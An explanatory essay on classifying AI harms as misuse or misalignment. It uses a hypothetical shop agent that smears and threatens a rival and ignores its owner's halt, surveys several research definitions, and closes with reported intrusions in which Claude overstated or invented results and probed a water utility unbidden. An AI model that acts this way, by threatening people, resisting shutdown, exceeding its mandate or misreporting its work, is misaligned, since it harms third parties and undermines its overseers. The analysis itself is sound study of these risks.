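# Misuse versus misalignment when a human supplies an AI system's goals

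## What the person supplies and what the AI supplies

An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal over many steps. It may send email, search the web, run code or spend money, and it works out most of the steps itself. The goal usually comes from a person. A shop owner might tell an agent to keep his revenue growing, give it access to his email, his payment system and the web, and leave it running for months. The outcome depends partly on the developer (the organisation that trained the model), partly on the operator (whoever sets the agent to work and gives it its goal, here the owner), and partly on the agent's plans.

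When an AI working toward a person's goal harms somebody, people who study AI risk usually call it misuse or misalignment. As a working definition, misuse is harm that the person directing the AI intends. Misalignment is an AI pursuing ends or means that the people it answers to did not want. Both words have rival definitions, but almost all of them agree on extreme cases. A fraudster who has an AI write his phishing letters is misusing it, and a system that copies itself to a hidden server against everyone's instructions is misaligned. Cases are harder to classify when a person supplies the goal and the AI supplies the plan, because the harm may come from the goal, the plan, or the combination of the two.

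Whether a risk is classed as misuse or misalignment affects how companies guard against it. They guard against misuse by screening users and training models to refuse bad requests, and against misalignment by changing what the model pursues and watching what it does. These efforts can conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse if they were aligned with human goals, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think techniques that don't increase it are possible in principle.

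### The argument about power

Much of the worry about misalignment rests on an argument about power-seeking. Money, computing capacity, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them whatever its final goal is. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. If the final goal is bad, or merely careless, people will want to stop the system, and the system will have a reason to prevent them. Unlike a melting reactor, it can plan against the people trying to contain it.

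*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, limits its argument to systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, meaning that the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose its moves, has this property. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, because the generator doesn't use the plan to choose its own next action. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict the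 effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted an attempt to switch it off.

An AI system can have incentives to gain power without inventing its own goals. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can be an agentic planner as soon as someone gives it a task, even if it has no objectives between tasks. He also grants that a system with perfectly good objectives has incentives to gain power, but he suggests that those objectives may keep it within bounds by limiting which ways of gaining power are acceptable. The objective "keep revenue growing" includes no such limits.

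### Dividing the properties between a person and a machine

One objection is that the three properties need not belong to one system. A person with ambitions and a good grasp of politics can supply the planning and strategic awareness, while a machine with neither supplies the capability. The people behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, did roughly this. The worm was sophisticated, but they supplied all the strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

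Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), argues that a tool without goals can do nearly the same mental work as an agent, but a person has to look at the objective, decide what would serve it, and ask the tool for that. Goal-directedness automates those decisions. Grace doubts that this always helps much. Someone who multiplies quickly in his head may buy cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator, but for one large financial decision the few seconds the calculator takes hardly matter. She still expects agents to keep some advantages, since every part of an agent's work can take the final goal into account, and some tools may be impossible to train without producing an agent.

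The person may do all the planning and have the AI carry it out, or may only state a goal and leave everything else to the AI. A human-AI bundle is an arrangement in which a person supplies the goal and one or more AI systems do the larger share of the work by supplying planning and capability. Strategic awareness can come from the person, the AI, or both.

The objection may not change anything, because if the owner and his agent have all three properties between them, Carlsmith's argument may simply apply to the pair. His text contains support for and against this reading. He describes an imaginary company where one module predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks. No single module has the goal of maximising earnings, but together they form a strategically aware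 planner. People could do some of the sub-tasks, which Carlsmith thinks might be a useful check, though he expects efficiency to push them out over time. Elsewhere he counts agents made up largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human, which would put many combinations of people and AI outside his topic.

He remarks in a footnote that if the person's part does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine performs it. This point seems to deserve more weight than either of those passages. An owner who reads every email before it goes out constrains the system, while one who typed one sentence in March and hasn't looked since is closer to being part of how the system was set up.

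### Ways of supplying a goal

A supplied goal is an objective that a person gives to an AI system. A standing goal is a supplied goal that the system keeps pursuing over many steps or sessions without anyone asking again. People supply goals in several ways, and each leaves the AI something different to fill in.

Developers supply an AI system's goals through training. They reward some outputs and not others, adjusting the model until it mostly produces the kind that earns reward. They don't have to state the goal in words, and many different goals may fit the same rewards. In an experiment that Carlsmith recounts, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to barricade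 themselves with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The researchers had supplied the goal, but the agents learned to control the resources during training. This is weak evidence about strategic power-seeking, because the world was tiny, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and, as Carlsmith points out, the researchers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

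The same gap could appear in business. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how misaligned AI might lead to catastrophe, includes one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which a model trained to make money might carry out illegal market manipulation. Ngo argues that the goals that survive training best are those that many tasks reinforce. These may include honesty and obedience. They may also include tricks such as sounding persuasive, and all-purpose strategies such as gathering information, power and resources, if the people overseeing the training fail to catch them.

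Operators mostly work later and in plain language. One of their tools is the system prompt, text that the operator writes in advance and the software places before each conversation. The owner's sentence about revenue would naturally go there. He writes it before he knows what will come up, so it leaves open nearly everything about how the agent should increase revenue. It probably also omits when the agent should stop and what it should do if revenue can't grow further.

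Agents that run for weeks may also read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, such as house rules, notes on earlier work, and requests the owner would otherwise have to repeat. The owner can easily add to this file and forget what it contains. An instruction he wrote during a price war in spring will still influence the agent in autumn, and if newer instructions contradict it, the agent's interpretation determines which one it follows. Some set-ups also let the agent write to the file, and after a few months it may be hard to tell which of the goals in it came from the owner.

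A single request leaves the AI to choose the means, even though it looks safest because the task ends and the person sees the result. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to fix a storage overflow and deletes the production database. The agent may still be pursuing the task, since deleting data frees up space, but permission to free up space does not include permission to destroy the database. The paper calls this "capability misuse" by the agent, so "misuse" does not always mean misuse by a human. If the agent had instead abandoned the storage problem and made destroying data its goal, the same command would count as "task drift".

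In practice these layers combine. The shop's agent has whatever dispositions its developer trained into the model, hopefully including a reluctance to threaten people. The owner adds his prompt, file and requests. Where he leaves something unspecified, the training strongly influences what the agent does.

### Wiener's bottle factory

Even when an owner chooses an AI agent's goal, what the agent does with that goal is not always misuse by the owner. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a hypothetical bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

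Wiener compared this to old stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. Wiener argued that trouble follows wherever two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. The trouble gets worse when the machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for anyone to step in. He wrote that people who start such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

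A human supplies every goal in these examples, but it would be odd to call the factory owner a misuser, because he wanted to sell bottles and he ruins himself. On the working definitions, his case is misalignment, even though he supplied the goal. Who supplied the goal is therefore a separate question from what that person intended.

Wiener's formulation concerns people who give a machine a purpose they did not really want, so it offers no help against someone who specifies exactly what he wants and wants something vile. His machines are also more literal-minded than a present-day model need be. Grace makes a related point about human values. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a model that has learned from a great many photographs of faces almost never does, and a model that learned human values equally well might not omit the important parts either. By the same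 reasoning, an agent told to grow a shop's revenue might understand that the owner did not mean "by any method whatever". But a model can represent what somebody meant without acting on it, and the owner has no easy way to check whether it will.

### One shop, four variants

The shop resembles one of Grace's own examples. While setting out the case she later criticises, she describes an advanced AI whose only objective is to maximise company revenue. It earns well for a time, then gains enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. She contrasts it with a system that acts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. That system makes strategic plans and forecasts the market but never does anything outlandish, because outlandish plans aren't part of the behaviour its designers gave it. The owner's agent might turn out either way, for example when it has to contend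 with a rival shop.

In variant A the owner orders the agent to ruin the rival, and it drives the rival's customers away with false complaints and fake reviews. The owner intended this harm and is pleased with the result. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, and from the owner's side this is such a case. The developer presumably did not want its model to do this, so A is a slightly less clear case of misuse than it looks.

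In Variant B, the owner has no malicious intent and asks only for growth. The agent finds that the rival's discounts are holding revenue down, and it emails the rival, threatening a campaign of complaints unless the rival raises its prices. Nobody told it to do this, and the owner would have refused if it had asked. The threat is an unsanctioned means, a step towards the owner's goal that he did not authorise. It resembles the deleted database, and it is misalignment on the working definition. Still, the owner gave an open-ended goal and a payment account to a system whose behaviour he couldn't predict, and the rival may not accept his surprise as an excuse.

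In variant C the agent sends the same threat, but the owner has done more to bring it about. He has added "never back down" to the standing instructions and stopped reading the logs of what the agent does. He didn't order a threat and doesn't know of one. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who learned too late that something was wrong, he gave up an available means of finding out. He intends no harm, so the working definition of misuse doesn't fit. Misalignment fits only if the agent has departed from what he asked for, which depends on how much "never back down" permits. A human sales manager would probably take it to mean stubborn haggling, though it doesn't explicitly rule out a threat.

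Like A, Variant D begins with an order to do harm. The owner wants a burst of bad reviews of a rival. The agent posts them, then gets the rival's payment account frozen and starts threatening the staff. The owner gets scared and calls it off, but the agent carries on. He intended only the reviews, and after he calls a halt, even the original goal is his only in the sense that he once supplied it. The distinction between capability misuse and task drift helps with the frozen account, which goes well beyond what he ordered. It fits the agent's behavior after the halt badly, because by then the owner's objective has changed and the agent's has not.

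## Where the main definitions draw the line

Researchers usually decide whether a harm was misuse or misalignment by comparing what happened with what somebody wanted, but they disagree about whose wishes to use. Some use the developer's, some the operator's, and some those of several parties. Under a more recent proposal, the test is instead whether anything the agent received was malicious.

The four variants of the shop can serve as test cases. In A, the owner ordered the smear campaign. In B, he never asked for the threat. In C, the same threat came after the instruction to "never back down", and the logs went unread. In D, the bad reviews grew into something he couldn't call off.

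### The developer's intent

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from causing harm on a scale that would matter to humanity as a whole. They describe four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
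- **Mistakes:** a short sequence of the AI's outputs causes harm that the developer did not intend and the AI did not know would follow.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

They mean these definitions to apply to harm from AI in general, so a quarrel between two shops is within their range.

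It is unclear what it means for a program to act "knowingly", so Shah and colleagues look for what they call intrinsic reasons. An intrinsic reason is a factor behind an output that the AI system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or in its training process. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) to detect it. Behaviour is misaligned when the system produces harmful outputs for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. Those reasons may lie in bad training inputs, such as a reward for the wrong thing, or in flawed cognition, such as a goal nobody wanted the model to acquire.

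Extrinsic reasons lie in the world outside the system. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody had told the AI about the funeral, so they call the joke a mistake. They would generally also call it a mistake if a system designed a new compound on request with no way of knowing that the compound was dangerously destructive.

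This notion of knowledge is very broad. A loan-scoring system that marks down applicants from a minority group counts as misaligned, because some part of the model responds to group membership. So does a trading system whose training taught it to sincerely believe that its insider trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues also describe misalignment as the area where the AI is an adversary, which doesn't fit a loan scorer well. The breadth is convenient in the shop case, though, because nobody has to settle whether the agent has anything like a guilty mind.

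Variant B is misalignment on this test. The agent wrote the threat itself, so it had the information to recognise it as one, and a developer that tries to keep its models from threatening people would not endorse whatever led to that email. The case would count as a mistake if the agent had instead sent an ordinary complaint about a misleading advertisement, and the rival had lost its licence as a result because it was already under investigation for reasons the agent couldn't discover. The harm would then depend on a fact outside the system.

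Variant A is misuse, assuming the developer objects to smear campaigns. Read literally, it is also misalignment. The agent can tell that the reviews it is writing are fake, and it probably complied because of a gap in its refusal training, which its developer would hardly endorse. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence, gives this reading some support. It raises the possibility that users can talk AI systems into fulfilling harmful requests because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Goal misgeneralisation is also one of the two sources of misalignment that Shah and colleagues name.

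They would probably accept the double label. They write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that they do not intend a categorisation. They grouped the routes to harm by the countermeasures that work against them, and bad human actors call for different countermeasures from bad AI ones. Their example of a mixed case is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In such cases they would mainly combine the countermeasures for both areas, but they leave open whether some combinations need countermeasures of their own. D is also a mixed case, because the reviews are misuse and the frozen account, the threats to staff and the refusal to stop are misalignment.

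The definitions fit variant C less well. The owner intends no harm, so it isn't misuse, and the developer objects to the threat as much as in B. The classification is therefore the same as for B, and "never back down" and the unread logs don't affect it. None of the four areas accounts for a user's carelessness, because mistakes depend on what the AI didn't know, and structural risks exclude any harm that one person could have prevented by behaving differently.

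The test also depends on the developer having good intentions. If a company built a model for smear campaigns and sold it to the owner, the harm in A would be exactly what the developer intended, so A would count as neither misuse nor misalignment. Shah and colleagues were writing a plan for a company that wants to prevent harm, so the omission hardly matters there, but it matters more to anyone who wants to apply the definitions to every developer.

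### The operator's intent

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition in a blog post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this "intent alignment." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want.

The important word in Christiano's definition is "trying". If an AI believes that its operator wants apples and buys some, Christiano counts it as aligned even if the operator doesn't want them. An aligned AI can make errors, including moral and psychological ones. He granted that a broader definition would be defensible, but preferred his own because broader ones include problems that he thought less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Shah and colleagues also divided problems by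 technique, but drew the line in a different place.

Under Christiano's definition, the agent in variant A is aligned with its owner because it is trying to do what he wants. The harm comes from his wishes. The definition contains no account of misuse, so people who use it and call the case misuse need a further standard to explain what is wrong with those wishes.

Whether B counts as misalignment depends on what the agent believed and cared about. If it knew the owner would object to a threat, or didn't care what he would think, it was misaligned. If it believed he would be pleased, the threat was an error by an aligned agent. Even if the threat served the owner's goal of raising revenue, that wouldn't make the agent aligned, because the definition concerns what he wants the agent to do, and he can want revenue without wanting the agent to do whatever brings it in.

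Christiano expects an aligned AI to try to do what its operator wants, including when it is unsure of his preferences and has to decide whether to ask. Almost any shopkeeper would want to hear about a plan to threaten a competitor before the agent carried it out, so an agent that didn't ask was probably not trying very hard to do what he wanted. This isn't proof, because the agent might also have misjudged whether he wanted to be consulted.

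The same uncertainty affects C, where "never back down" makes an honest misreading more likely. If the agent sincerely took the phrase to cover threats, it is aligned but mistaken under Christiano's definition. It is still misaligned under Shah and colleagues' developer's-intent test, because a false belief about what is acceptable can itself be an intrinsic reason that the designers reject.

In D the agent is aligned with the owner while it posts the reviews, and misaligned after he tells it to stop, provided that it received and understood the message. An agent that wants the rival ruined and an agent that wants to do as the owner says will both post the reviews, but only the second will stop when told to, so nobody could have distinguished them before then.

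Christiano is not consistent about whose wishes count. His 2018 definition uses the operator's, but in the interview he speaks of what "we" want, and his stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The two readings lead to the same verdict on the paperclip AI but to different verdicts on variant A, because the owner wants fake reviews and humanity presumably does not.

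### Several parties at once

One option is to define misalignment without choosing a single party whose intentions count. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The chapter's opening summary, however, refers to a system's goals rather than its behaviour, and a box on the causes of misalignment mentions only the developers' intentions. The 2025 edition required a conflict with the intentions of both the developers and the users.

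Replacing "both" with a list of alternatives changes the verdict on A. Under the 2025 wording the agent is not misaligned, because the user got what he asked for, but under the 2026 wording it is aligned with the owner and misaligned with the developer, the rival and probably society. Bengio and colleagues also list malicious use separately from malfunctions and systemic risks, and A belongs under malicious use whether or not the agent counts as misaligned.

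B is easy to classify as misalignment under either wording, because nobody wanted the threat. The case resembles an example in both editions, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin him. The chatbot was misaligned in the sense that no one intended it to use language that way.

In C the agent is misaligned with everyone except possibly the owner, whose intentions are unclear. In D it is at first aligned only with the owner, and later with nobody.

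The word "propensity" also matters, because one threatening email does not establish a propensity. To find out whether the agent in B was misaligned in this sense, someone would have to run the same model many times in similar circumstances and count the threats. That is feasible, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a replica of the shop might behave differently in the real one.

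The weakness of this test is that it can't determine whether an agent was misaligned until someone names a party, as in "the agent was misaligned with the developer." That seems acceptable, though, because most of the apparent contradictions about variant A disappear once each speaker names the party they mean.

### Any malicious component

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) try to give every harmful act exactly one label. They argue that researchers use "misalignment" inconsistently, sometimes for plain misuse, so they offer a formal definition.

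One definition of loss of control represents a scenario as *s* = (*x*, *q*, *t*), where *x* is the context, *q* the query and *t* the set of available tools. An agent is a function *f* that takes a scenario and returns an action *f*(*s*). The set 𝒜₊ contains the possible actions that accord with human ethical norms, and loss of control occurs whenever the agent's action falls outside 𝒜₊.

To sort these cases, they divide scenarios into benign ones, S₊, and malicious ones, S₋. A scenario is malicious if "any component carries malicious intent", whether a deceptive context, an adversarial query or an unsafe tool. They also divide agents into normal ones, *f*₊, and intentionally compromised ones, *f*₋, and the normal agents into functionally reliable ones, *f*₊↑, and unreliable ones, *f*₊↓. For any action outside 𝒜₊:

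- it is misuse if *s* ∈ S₋ or *f* = *f*₋;
- it is malfunction if *s* ∈ S₊ and *f* = *f*₊↓;
- it is misalignment if *s* ∈ S₊ and *f* = *f*₊↑.

Misalignment covers the cases that involve neither malice nor malfunction. Their example of malfunction is an AI with a rule against overriding the emergency doors unless a life is at stake. During a fire, it leaves a man locked in a storeroom because it interprets the rule as forbidding it to let him out. Their example of misalignment is a hospital assistant that summarises patient records. When a rush of patients arrives and a doctor wants the next summary quickly, it sends the records to an outside server that will process them faster. Nobody asked it to do this, and nothing was broken, so the case is the same kind as variant B.

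The definitions reclassify much existing research. Chen and colleagues count cases in which harmful input leads a model astray as misuse, and cases that come from limited ability or faulty surrounding software as malfunction. They also count as misuse the harms that arise from further training an initially aligned model, as when a coding model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after extra training on insecure code. This doesn't quite follow from their own rule, which covers agents that someone has *intentionally* compromised, because they acknowledge that such training can distort a model's values inadvertently. A developer who spoils a model by accident has not misused it in any ordinary sense, and it is unclear how the formal definitions would classify the resulting harm.

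Variant A is misuse because the query is malicious. B is misalignment if the agent is functionally reliable and malfunction if it isn't. "Never back down" isn't malicious, so C is classified the same way as B. This matches the test scenarios Chen and colleagues built, which can put pressure on the agent and still be benign as long as nobody explicitly asks for anything harmful.

Under this rule, everything the agent does in D is misuse, including freezing the rival's account, threatening the staff and ignoring the halt, because the owner's order for fake reviews is malicious and one malicious component is enough. A defender of the rule could treat the moment after the halt as a new scenario with a benign query, "stop", but its context would still include the original order. The new scenario would therefore be malicious too, unless an order stops carrying malicious intent once its author withdraws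 it.

This is a poor result because Chen and colleagues list resistance to shutdown among the main motives behind misalignment, and the agent in D is resisting something very close to shutdown. Under their rule, a single nasty sentence early on makes all later defiance count as misuse.

The rule makes sense for their purpose, which was to measure whether agents misbehave of their own accord. For that, they need to exclude every scenario in which malice might have been the cause, including scenarios like D. The rule goes wrong only as a way of classifying incidents.

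Chen and colleagues' definition also handles prompt injection better than the developer's-intent test does. In this attack, described by Bengio and colleagues, someone hides instructions in a website or database to hijack an agent that reads them. Suppose the rival hides such instructions on its own site, and the owner's agent reads them and starts refunding all his customers. Chen and colleagues can call this misuse because the context is deceptive. Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the user intends, and the only obvious user here is the victim, so their definition doesn't clearly cover the case.

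### Loss of control and its three kinds

People also discuss these cases as loss of control, a category whose boundaries have shifted between editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition distinguished three kinds, based on whether AI systems actively undermine human control and, if they do, whether somebody designed or instructed them to.

In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments in this direction. In unintentional active loss of control, a system hides what it is doing or makes itself hard to shut down without being told to. In intentional active loss of control, someone instructs the system to behave this way. That person might want to cause harm or protect the system from interference,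 or might believe that humanity ought to give way to superior AI. A single motivated person with a capable enough system might cause this kind of loss of control by instructing the system to resist interference and ignore later requests. According to the 2025 report, there had been little work on safeguards against this, and there was limited evidence about how many people would want to try.

Shah and colleagues divide loss of control among their other risk areas instead of treating it as a separate one. They class it as misuse when it is active and intentional, misalignment when it is active and unintentional, and structural risk when it is passive. They expect the countermeasures against someone who deliberately sets an AI loose to resemble those against a terrorist who uses one to develop weapons.

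In Variant D, the agent's refusal to stop is unintentional active loss of control on a very small scale, and so misalignment. If the owner had added the line "ignore anyone who tells you to stop, including me" to the standing instructions, the same refusal would be intentional, and so misuse. The difference matters before the agent starts work, since somebody might have refused this owner access to it. Once the agent is running and won't stop, the people trying to contain it have much the same problem in either case.

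Passive loss of control and structural risk also match less closely than they seem to. The owner in C stops reading the logs, which is a small-scale case of passive loss of control. It isn't a structural risk, because he could have prevented the harm by reading them.

Bengio and colleagues kept only part of the scheme in 2026. The chapter covers active loss of control, and a footnote says that the section on human autonomy partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind. The labels "intentional" and "unintentional" no longer organise the discussion, but the chapter still distinguishes systems that someone directs to undermine control from systems that do so because they are misaligned. It also adds that people who grow attached to AI systems may be motivated to free them from restrictions. The whole chapter is classed under malfunctions, however, so a system that follows its owner's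 order to escape control is misuse for Shah and colleagues but comes under malfunctions for Bengio and colleagues, even though they don't disagree about what the system did.

Other writers have kept the older terms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on unintentional active loss of control, and a footnote explains that "unintentional" describes the humans, not the AI. The footnote is needed because an AI that schemes against its overseers could also be said to cause loss of control intentionally. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) treats active versus passive and intentional versus unintentional as separate distinctions. This allows for a fourth kind of loss of control, missing from the 2025 report, in which someone deliberately lets human oversight lapse.

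Definitions of "loss of control" also vary in strength. For Chen and colleagues, a single fake review counts as loss of control. For Bengio and colleagues, systems must operate outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain, so even the last stage of D doesn't qualify as long as the owner can cut off the agent's access to his accounts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes an intermediate scheme from 2025 that ranks cases by severity and persistence, from "deviation" (low on both) through "bounded" loss of control (severe but easy to interrupt) to "strict" loss of control (high on both). Under this scheme, the shop case would be a deviation.

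### Disagreements about words and about facts

One way to tell whether people disagree about the facts of a case or about words is to imagine that they all knew everything about it, including what was happening inside the model. If they would still disagree, they are disagreeing about words.

The disagreement over Variant A is about words. Nobody disputes that the owner ordered the campaign, that the agent carried it out and that the developer would object. Whether people call the agent aligned or misaligned depends only on whose wishes they have in mind. The last stage of D is similar. Chen and colleagues would call it misuse and the other tests point to misalignment, but people using any of these tests could accept the same account of what the agent did. The choice of word can still matter, because someone who reads "misuse" in an incident report may look for a bad customer and overlook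 an agent that won't stop. Some critics, including Katja Grace, David Krueger and Richard Ngo, object to the two-way division itself.

The disagreement about B is mostly over facts, namely whether the agent expected the owner to approve, whether the same model would do it again, and whether it was working properly. With those answers, each test would give a firm verdict. If the agent was working properly, knew that the owner would object and would do the same again, all four would call it misaligned. The answers are hard to get at present. Shah and colleagues would count the agent as "knowing" even if their probe were possible only in principle, which helps with the definition but doesn't help an investigator.

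C involves both a factual uncertainty and a gap in the vocabulary. It is unclear what the owner meant by three words, and he may never have thought about it, so there may be no fact to find. The developer may never have considered the phrase either, so the developer's-intent test has to rely on what the designers *would* have endorsed. The vocabulary gap would remain however much one learned about the owner's carelessness, because none of the four tests has a label for it.

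The table gives D three rows, because most of the tests change their verdict as it unfolds.

| Variant | Developer's intent | Operator's intent | Several parties | Any malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: owner orders a smear campaign, agent obeys | Misuse; read literally, misalignment too | Aligned with the owner | Aligned with the owner, misaligned with the developer and society | Misuse |
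| B: owner asks for growth, agent threatens the rival | Misalignment | Misaligned, unless the agent honestly expected his approval | Misaligned with everyone | Misalignment, or malfunction if the agent is unreliable |
| C: same threat after "never back down" and unread logs | Misalignment | Unclear; an honest misreading counts as aligned | Misaligned with the developer and society, unclear for the owner | Misalignment, or malfunction if the agent is unreliable |
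| D, reviews as ordered | Misuse; read literally, misalignment too | Aligned with the owner | Aligned with the owner, misaligned with the developer and society | Misuse |
| D, frozen account and threats to staff | Misalignment | Depends on what the agent took the order to include | Misaligned with the developer and society, probably with the owner | Misuse |
| D, after the halt | Misalignment | Misaligned, if the agent understood the halt | Misaligned with everyone | Misuse |

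## A harmful goal carried out faithfully

In variant A of the shop, the owner gets the harm he asked for, though he may do very little himself. He chooses the harmful goal, usually chooses the victim too, and states both. The agent breaks the goal into tasks, carries them out with its tools, looks at the results and decides what to try next. At some point it reports back, and he approves the next stage, changes the order or lets it run.

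The person who supplies the goal doesn't need to understand the steps in between. He has to know that bad reviews hurt a shop, but he doesn't need to be able to write two hundred of them in different voices. Splitting up the work also makes it harder for the model to recognise what it is helping with. Checking which passwords still work, for example, is routine network maintenance but also a step in breaking into a network. A model that judges each request separately may help with the break-in without ever receiving a request it would refuse.

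Most of the detailed evidence about AI systems faithfully carrying out a person's harmful goal comes from computer intrusions, where investigators can often recover the instructions the person typed. This sample is skewed because it includes only people who were caught.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation that had used its model Claude. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

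Human operators chose the targets. They had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that split each operation into technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in for a few decisions, approving the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to get further in, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

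Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, and it doesn't say what counts as a unit of tactical work. Measured by time, the human share in the example above is between 1 and 14 per cent. The humans' share of the work is a poor guide to their responsibility, because there would have been no campaign without them, and they could have stopped an intrusion by withholding approval at any step that required it.

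Outside security researchers disputed the claim of near-autonomy soon after Anthropic made it. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do what nobody else could. Others complained, fairly, that Anthropic had published nothing they could check. The company named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder in their own systems. But the dispute is about how much the AI did, which doesn't change the classification. Even if Claude did only a third of the work, people still supplied a harmful goal and the AI still worked towards it.

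It is less clear whether Claude knew it was working towards that goal. The operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their framework gave it tasks that looked legitimate on their own. On that account, Claude thought it was helping with a security test.

Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

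### Better-documented cases from 2026

The evidence is firmer for a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies, because people outside the AI companies recovered the attacker's materials. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the materials in late February 2026. The industrial-security company Dragos, which helped investigate, gives its own account in *AI in the Breach*.

The attacker seems to have been one person. Hackread reported in *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* that the hacker got into nine agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude Code and an OpenAI model. Gambit's researchers counted 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five per prompt. Claude Code ran about three quarters of the remote commands, which, unlike "tactical work", can be counted. The OECD's incident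 entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), puts the theft at 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data, but also records a denial from the authorities.

In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a news report according to which Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. The GTG-1002 operators had to disguise their purpose, whereas this hacker got past an objection that Claude had raised.

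The AI also seems to have added a target. One victim was a municipal water and drainage utility. Dragos found that Claude, without being directed to them, identified the systems next to the utility's industrial controls as critical infrastructure and looked for a way in. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attempt failed, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* notes that the models invented no new techniques for attacking industrial controls.

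Whether this still counts as faithful service depends on what the hacker wanted. If he wanted any valuable access he could get, Claude served his goal by noticing a target he would want. If he wanted tax records and didn't care about the water supply, the step looks more like the frozen payment account in variant D. Someone who gives an AI a harmful goal in general terms may not have a view about every target that would serve it.

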